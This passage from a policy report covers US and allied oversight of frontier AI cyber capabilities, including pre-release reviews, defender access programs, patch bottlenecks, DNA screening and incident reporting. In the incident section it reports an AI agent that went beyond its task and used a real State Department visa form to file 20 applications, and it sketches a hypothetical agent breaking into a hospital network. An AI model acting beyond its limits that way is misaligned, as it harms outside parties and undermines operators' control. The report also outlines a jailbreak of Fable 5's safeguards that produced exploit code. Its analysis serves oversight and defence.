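8. Appeal. The developer can ask a different authority to overturn the decision.

### What governments know that private assessors don't

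A private assessor can build a realistic hospital network for a test, but it has to guess which attacks matter most. A government may know which software flaws a hostile intelligence service is already using, and it can check whether a model finds them. Because the test is secret, the developer can't train the model to do well on it. Private assessors face a similar problem when they test for weapons risks, because they need to know the right answer to judge whether the model's answer is dangerous, and some of those answers are classified.

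Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports.

Secret tests also have drawbacks. A developer may receive a finding without being allowed to see the evidence for it. And the agency with the best information may have other interests. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, collects foreign intelligence partly by breaking into networks, so it could have reasons not to disclose a flaw that a new model would help everyone find and fix.

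### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners," and help the government choose those partners.

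The 30 days therefore end before the first outside partners get the model, possibly well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The order deals only with cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes.

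The deadline for the framework was August 1. Two days later, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) that the framework was final, citing an official. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, also described it as final, and as voluntary. But the White House did not publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain, whose testers depend on early access to American models.

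The reasons for keeping the tests secret don't apply to the whole procedure. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that US export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order and almost two months before the framework was ready. The two share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

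On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

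Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could write the same exploit code.

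Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

The public already had Fable 5, so the government's decision was closer to an emergency recall than a pre-release review. The government also acted in the wrong order, deciding before anyone had compared the model with others already available. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it, but the company named the models it used, so others can try to repeat the test. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that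 they were extraordinarily strong.

The government had a reason to act quickly. A bypass that worked on a wide range of requests could have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. But asking Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests for a few days might have contained that risk without taking the model away from people who used it for other things.

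### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, although it had been showing the model to officials for about a month. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

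The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had raised concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that OpenAI could go ahead with the release (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and the company set the public launch for July 9.

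This went better than the Fable 5 suspension. The restrictions lasted 13 days, no customer lost a tool they already relied on, and testing came before the public release. But by June 26 officials had already had about a month to look at the model, so from OpenAI's point of view the process took around six weeks, and no published rule defined when it began.

### Whether this is licensing

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI strategy while working in the White House, argued in late June that the voluntary program was really involuntary licensing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a license. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every public release until they had a safety standard.

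A White House official rejected this description of the GPT-5.6 case. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the executive order, whose testing provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

The official is right about the order, but the order leaves the government's other legal powers in place, and Commerce used one of them against Fable 5. OpenAI had just watched a competitor's model go offline, so it had a strong reason to agree to a voluntary delay. It described its cooperation as a short-term step and the best path to a wider release, and it objected to making such a process the default. Ball's description fit events during those weeks better than the official's did, but his prediction was wrong because both models reached the public before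 the framework was finished.

Ball agrees that the security risks are serious, but his main concern is the downsides of handling them this way. Developers earn back much of what they spend on training in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay uses up about 11% of it, and a 60-day delay half. The loss is smaller if rivals' models also have to wait. Ball also argues that developers need large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards, and that limiting the best models to a few approved organizations would give more power to already powerful groups.

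### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. She proposes to judge any review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

| Question | What she wants | What the US had in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Published categories of ability and a standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model needs review | A classified threshold |
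| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | A fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power | Up to 30 days, with no published rule on the start, on extensions or on what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 approved organizations by August, with no published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | A letter to Anthropic without specific details |
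| What will the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | A secret framework; CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments |

Developers often can't predict how good a model will be at hacking. De Mooy would use a compute threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and further checks after major changes. A developer could then predict whether it would face a review, but not the result.

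### The American AI Security Act

On November 10, 2026, Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

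| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Risks | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
| If the NSA wants changes | The order gives it no power to insist | The developer generally has to make them before release |
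| If the government runs out of time | Not specified | The developer may release the model |

The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and others, which partly answers the objection that the NSA sets its own standard. The bill went to two House committees and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Allowing release after a missed deadline protects developers from officials who never answer, but a shortage of testers would then let dangerous models through without a review. An agency running out of time might instead recommend heavy restrictions to be safe, since its recommendations would usually bind the developer. Congress could make both problems visible by requiring the NSA to report how many reviews it failed to finish and how often it asked for changes in the last few days before a deadline.

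### Who can do the testing

Three public bodies do most of this work in the US, Britain and the EU, or have the power to. Their resources and powers differ greatly:

| Body | Staff and money | Power to obtain a model | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute | None of its own; relies on agreements with developers | Tests of American models with the UK in 2024 and of DeepSeek's Chinese models in 2025; reportedly told in June 2026 to stop publishing |
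| AI Security Institute (UK) | £100 million in initial funding in 2023; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 | None; relies on agreements with developers | Joint tests with the US and its own research on cyber, biological and other risks |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists | Can demand access under the AI Act | Known mainly for guidance such as the code of practice |

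The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three, but developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval. Britain built the largest technical staff but can test a model only if its developer agrees.

CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that CAISI is independent, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

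### What one review takes

Checking a specific claim about a safeguard takes fairly little work. If a developer claims that a filter blocks at least 99% of attempts with a known technique, testers who make 300 varied attempts without getting through can be about 95% confident that the claim is true. This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do.

Searching for unknown attack techniques takes far more computing power than testing known ones. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in A100 chips (an older Nvidia model), on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards on many kinds of request. A government that wanted to repeat the search in 30 days would need about 970 of these chips running nonstop. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or a seventh of the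 US AI Safety Institute's budget for fiscal year 2024. Government testers could instead check a sample of OpenAI's results and use the rest of their time to try attacks that OpenAI did not.

The bigger problem is staffing. Suppose each of the five companies with CAISI agreements submits three models a year. A single team doing 30-day reviews back to back could finish only 12 of the 15, so three would wait or go unreviewed. Two teams could review all 15, but companies often release models at about the same time. In the last week of June, the government was dealing with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at once. A third team could handle such overlaps. If each team had ten people, the three teams would need 30 specialists, not counting lawyers and security staff.

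These specialists are hard to hire. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where salaries are much higher. The developers have offered to fill part of the gap, and Anthropic has promised computing power for government testers' research and staff to work alongside them. That makes reviews possible sooner, but the government would be relying on a company's engineers and computers to test the company's own product.

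### Political misuse

Officials who can hold back a model can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Axios' June 27 *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration had been in a bitter standoff for four months when the Fable 5 controls began to ease. Bove (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, which sounds much broader than fixing one bypass.

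The restrictions on OpenAI are some evidence against a personal vendetta toward Anthropic, although OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic lost a model it was already selling. German broadcaster DW links both cases to concern that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use the models to find software flaws. Without written reasons for the directive, outsiders can't tell how much the standoff influenced it.

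An appeal to another authority would help. So would De Mooy's proposal to make an agency notify an inspector general or Congress if it fails to publish its required reports. If the lapses continued, the whole program would need Congress to renew it.

Early access also gives the government a way to favor some companies, since those that get a powerful model first have an advantage over their competitors. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, the government's standards agency, to publish criteria for access based on what an organization does. A hospital network or a power company could then show that it qualified without White House connections.

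### Delay

A deadline limits delay, but a review will also go faster if the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as a serious problem. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
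- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for that comparison before they shut the model down. But the companies writing the scale benefit from low scores, so government testers should do the scoring and help set the thresholds.

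### Loss of expert staff

A review can also fail because qualified staff have left or are not allowed to work. Ball writes that senior officials fired CAISI's new head, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not talk to other agencies. CAISI still did the extra testing of GPT-5.6 a few weeks later.

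One remedy is to keep some of the expertise outside the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department sponsors these centers and contains the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgments they would be checking, than of the developers.

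Hatheway would instead fund a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits to test models before and after release and publish the results. These institutes would be harder for one administration to silence, but most could not run classified tests. A government could use both, with the research centers running the classified tests and the institutes repeating the unclassified ones in public.

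## How defenders get time and tools to prepare

Pre-release reviews, audits and hosting providers' filters do not protect against a model that someone has stolen, that its developer has published openly, or that a company outside the rules has built. But once a hospital has fixed a flaw in its records software, attackers cannot exploit it with any model. Protecting likely targets is therefore a separate layer, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan put two of their four lines of defense outside the AI companies.

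Defenders need time because a new model can find thousands of software flaws in a few weeks, and people then have to check the flaws, fix them and install the fixes. A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use the model before anyone else.

### How long the window lasts

The defender's window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its wide availability. The lag of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of this window, since anyone can run them without safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the lag at about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that they expected models capable of serious cyberattacks to be widely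 available within months, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software, fix 40 a week. In 17 weeks, or about four months, they fix 680 and leave 320 open. Users also have to install each fix. If that takes six weeks, only the fixes finished in the first 11 weeks protect anyone by week 17.

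| Weeks available | Fixes per week | Flaws not fixed | Flaws still exposed if installation takes six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 25 | 575 | 725 |
| 17 | 40 | 320 | 560 |
| 17 | 59 | 0 | 351 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would help a great deal, because the remaining flaws would matter less. Finding flaws faster would not improve any row of the table.

Defenders may have less time to prepare than the full lag. That time ends immediately if someone steals the model, and defenders lose part of it while the developer decides whom to give access. They may never have had this time for simpler attacks. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models.

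### Choosing and vetting the first defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a small group of organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. The group began with large technology companies, and Anthropic added more than 40 other organizations. The program later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

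Starting with software makers makes sense because one fix can protect everyone who uses the product. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A year earlier, the security engineer Chris Rohlf had complained in *The definition of cyber "defense"* (2025) that policymakers tend to count only the teams that respond to attacks as defenders, and not the engineers who can keep flaws out of software.

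OpenAI gave access to many more organizations. It began Trusted Access for Cyber in February and opened it in April to vetted agencies at every level of government. Its Daybreak program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's mainline models for ordinary security work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for riskier research. By September 3, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

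OpenAI vets customers on the principle that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). In November it added identity and account-security requirements for customers using a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, and began monitoring more closely for work outside the permitted scope.

Each added participant gives attackers another account to steal. If each organization has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in during the window, and break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 5% with 50 organizations and 86% with 2,000. A large program therefore needs to limit what each account can do, as Daybreak's tiers are meant to, and to cut off stolen accounts quickly.

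### From a reported flaw to a fix

By May 22, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic has not published how many of these the partners fixed. It gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. These are the figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026):

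| Stage, open-source projects only | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People have checked it | 1,752 |
| It is real | 1,587 |
| It is real and people agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic has reported a high or critical flaw to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers have patched it | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic points out that many reports were recent, that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some patches appear without an announcement. It also concedes that it was adding work for maintainers who already had too much. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly.

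The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The reports were recent, which partly explains why so little had been patched. His complaint about the data is fair, though nobody can publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers. An outside assessor could check the totals in confidence.

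Daybreak includes an open-source project called Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and write patches, and maintainers decide what to accept. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by October 25 Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 software projects. The engineers had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466. Not every finding is a serious flaw. The project began in June, so maintainers accepted roughly 25 patches a week, the rate in the first row of the earlier table.

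Writing patches for the maintainers seems to help, but a hurried patch can break something else. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 of its accepted changes and found 21 new faults, mostly in how the software worked. It reported that none weakened a security protection.

AI is also getting cheaper to use for this work. OpenAI spent $1.2 million using GPT-6 Cyber to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) notes that press accounts disagree about the result. In one, the model wrote working attacks for 948 flaws, and in the other, it prepared patches for 948 potential issues. Either way, the cost was about $1,300 per flaw or issue.

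### Installing the fix

The hardest test of this step so far involved two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let a stranger take over a server. Researchers at the security company Calif found one in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's security firm Wiz independently found both. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, planned to release patches on October 21.

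The flaws did not stay secret until then. On October 17, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on a decoy server it runs to attract attackers. It does not know how the attacker learned of them. On October 20, someone leaked details on an internet forum. French public offices, the Dutch cybersecurity center and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours of the release, and later millions.

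Nearly a week after the release, about 32.4 million PHP services still reported a vulnerable version, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. About 24 million services were running versions so old that the PHP developers had no finished update for them. Patching peaked on the second and third days and then dropped sharply, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

These counts rely on the version number that each server reports, so they include some servers that a supplier has repaired without changing the number and leave out about 58 million that hide it. Attempted attacks also may not have succeeded. By late October, exploitation was confirmed but mass attacks had not appeared, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

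Preparing the patches took about two months of a four-month window, and most of the owners who then needed to act could not simply install an update. Defenders of old systems need other protection, such as a firewall rule that blocks the attack or a plan for running without the website, and staged access does little for owners who have neither.

### Widening access

The last step is to give the model to more people. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, to the public 18 days after it reported that maintainers had patched 75 of those 530 flaws. It was therefore relying on Fable 5's safeguards to keep giving defenders time to prepare.

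A developer could instead widen access only when defenders have developed and installed fixes for a set share of the most serious vulnerabilities. This would tie the decision to how safe people are. But rivals and open-weight developers keep working in the meantime, and once their models catch up, holding back the original model mostly hurts defenders who are still outside the program.

### What OpenAI and its allies propose

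In October, OpenAI proposed a standard way to handle a critical flaw in widely used software, based on what it learned from PHP. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that protect many others get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defense, for example.
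3. Responders bring in government agencies.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators, once the fix and the date are settled.
5. Responders publish guidance after the patch comes out and keep helping people install it.

Early notice would go to organizations based on how many others they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would make the final choice. OpenAI has not decided how long a flaw should stay secret, or how to weigh early warning against the risk of a leak. It also asks whether governments or operators should use a flaw to regain access to systems they own or manage and patch them. This could secure some abandoned servers, but it would need clear legal limits because officials could use the same technique to enter systems they don't own or manage.

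The blueprint OpenAI published the same week covers more than emergencies. Besides the security duties for developers and hosts, OpenAI asks governments to help modernize cyber defenses and to strengthen public institutions.

In August, OpenAI published the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 100 organizations signed it at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several banks, and OpenAI later counted over 150. The signatories urge every organization to treat security as an immediate priority. They ask governments to pay for defenses at essential services that cannot afford them, and AI companies to provide model access, money, training and practical help.

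Many of the open letter's signatories would profit from public spending on cyber defense. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* lists the security vendors CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Zscaler alongside companies that sell the models. The advice to fix old software and tighten access is still sound, and security experts gave it long before AI. But the signatories set no amounts or deadlines for themselves, so nobody can tell whether they have done their part.

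The letter may still have legal effects. Companies generally have to take reasonable steps to protect data, and The National Law Review suggests that what counts as reasonable may be changing. A small hospital could then face a higher standard before it has the staff to meet it.

### Who does the work

The main federal agency for helping such hospitals is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its staff fell from roughly 3,300 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for its 2027 budget, $77 million (3%) more than the year before. They want more than $60 million to go to hiring for critical positions, MeriTalk reports. If each hire costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for about 300 people for a year, a third of the number lost. The proposal would also keep at least ten regional offices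 and one cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory, though one adviser could not do much for every water utility in a state as large as Texas.

Executive Order 14409 created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how organizations find and patch flaws. It also encourages agencies to get defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

OpenAI has promised $1 billion over six months for cyber defense at organizations such as water utilities and community banks. It will provide this as credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI is also training public-sector and water-system defenders in a pilot with a center that shares threat information among state and local governments, but it has not disclosed how many are taking part, according to Help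 Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

Credits are less useful to open-source maintainers, many of whom are unpaid volunteers. They already receive many worthless AI-written bug reports, and better models add more real ones. Even PHP has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The team had known about the underlying problem for two years but did not at first consider it urgent, and debated how to fix it without breaking other software. An AI found the flaw again, but this did not solve those problems. If OpenAI paid 1% of its commitment in cash, the $10 million would employ 50 engineers for a year at the same assumed cost.

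### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology has a similar layer in DNA order screening. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it. Companies that screen orders first compare the sequence with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist reviews the order and the customer, and can ask for proof of a legitimate use or refuse the order. The check works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a textbook, an open-weight model or a stolen model.

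The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members, who agree to screen orders, have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Tests of the screening have given mixed results. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After several suppliers updated their products, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The team ran the test only on computers and did not make the proteins.

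In an earlier test with worse results, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. The customers were real researchers, which may have reassured some sellers.

If companies with 80% of capacity screen their orders and the software catches 97% of dangerous ones, a careless attacker who picks a company at random has a 78% chance of being caught. Screening won't catch an attacker who looks for a company that doesn't do it. Raising coverage would therefore do more good than improving the software from 97% to 99%.

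American rules have not closed that gap. In 2024, the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered this policy replaced within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, no federal law required companies to screen orders paid for with private money. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill to require screening.

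### Who gets left out

Restricted access can favor large firms. A big bank, for example, can repair its systems while a community bank waits. OpenAI used this argument against Anthropic's approach. Baker said that defensive AI should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

Anthropic's choice was reasonable for the first few weeks, because fixes by large software makers also protect the community bank, but it becomes harder to justify as time passes. OpenAI's program is wider, but some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Published criteria for access would help with both programs, as would a rule that early users share their fixes and what they learn.

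### Harms that favor the attacker

A more serious objection is that in some areas defenders lose however much they spend, because an attacker needs only one of the 320 open flaws and the defender has to close them all. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a paper by Estonian officials and security specialists, accept much of this. They argue that a country cannot keep up by matching attackers' spending, because AI makes attacks easy to multiply while defense takes more and more effort. They propose deciding which services must never fail, protecting those first, and making sure that no single incident is decisive. For example, a ransomware attack is much less valuable against a hospital that can treat patients using paper records for three days.

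Some weaknesses also take longer to repair than the time defenders are likely to get. On December 2, 2026, CISA warned that the most advanced models can break encryption that protects communications, and urged companies to replace it. Eight large technology companies promised to help their customers switch to newer methods, but neither they nor CISA gave details, according to Qubit's *Veszélybe kerülhet az internet biztonsága, a techcégek közös nyilatkozatban ígérik annak megerősítését* (2026). Replacing encryption means changing equipment and software in almost every organization, which would take much longer than four months.

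Rohlf is more optimistic about software and expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can remove flaws before a product ships. Anthropic also expects important code to end up much safer than it is now. They may well be right about new software, but the millions of servers running outdated PHP suggest that old systems will stay exposed for years.

Biological threats are harder to defend against than software flaws because a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, and it can't be sent out remotely like a software patch. Screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks can make an attack harder or less deadly, but giving defenders a few months' head start would not make a population safe. Keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of widely available models therefore matters more for biological weapons than for software flaws, and defenders' preparations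 are a poor reason to relax those controls.

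## How companies and governments report and handle incidents

An AI agent can break into a hospital's network without the hospital noticing. The developer may have a full record of what the agent did, but the hospital can't repair the damage or fix the vulnerability until someone tells it about the break-in.

The main American guidance on handling incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking don't count, because the agencies treat them as instructed. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of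 an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The new category matters because rules about cyberattacks wouldn't cover some of these events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026 without hacking anything.

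### From detection to published lessons

Suppose that during a developer's test, an AI agent gets onto the internet and enters a hospital's records system. A full response has eight steps, and the deadlines given here are suggestions.

| Step | Who acts | By when | What information must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitors, or the hospital's | While the agent is running | Which agent it is, what its task was and what it is doing, to someone who can stop it |
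| Preserve records | The developer and the hospital | At once, before any routine deletion | The model version, logs, the agent's reasoning and the actions that safeguards blocked |
| Tell the victim | The developer | Within 24 hours of discovery | When and how the agent got in, what it touched, and whom to call |
| Tell the authority | The developer | Within 72 hours of discovery | The same facts, plus whether similar agents are still running |
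| Warn others | The authority and the maker of the flawed software | Within days, or hours if attackers are already using the flaw | How to spot and block the attack, without the hospital's name |
| Contain | The developer and the hospital | From the first alert | Which passwords to cancel and which connections to close |
| Investigate | The developer, with an outside assessor if the case is serious | First findings within 30 days | Why the controls failed and who knew |
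| Publish lessons | The developer and the authority | Once the flaw is fixed | The cause, the timeline and what changed |

Containment comes sixth but has to start with the first alert, because nobody should wait for a form before stopping the agent.

Under the federal practices summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should also notify organizations whose systems the agent passed through to reach its final target. The practices also call for people to verify the key facts, and any model that helps investigate should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Before restarting, the developer should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

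### What the law counts as an incident

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
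| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
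| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law; the office publishes anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

New York uses the same 72-hour deadline as Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to the US Commerce Department. Because the bill would override state reporting duties, its definition of a serious incident would largely determine which incidents American officials hear about.

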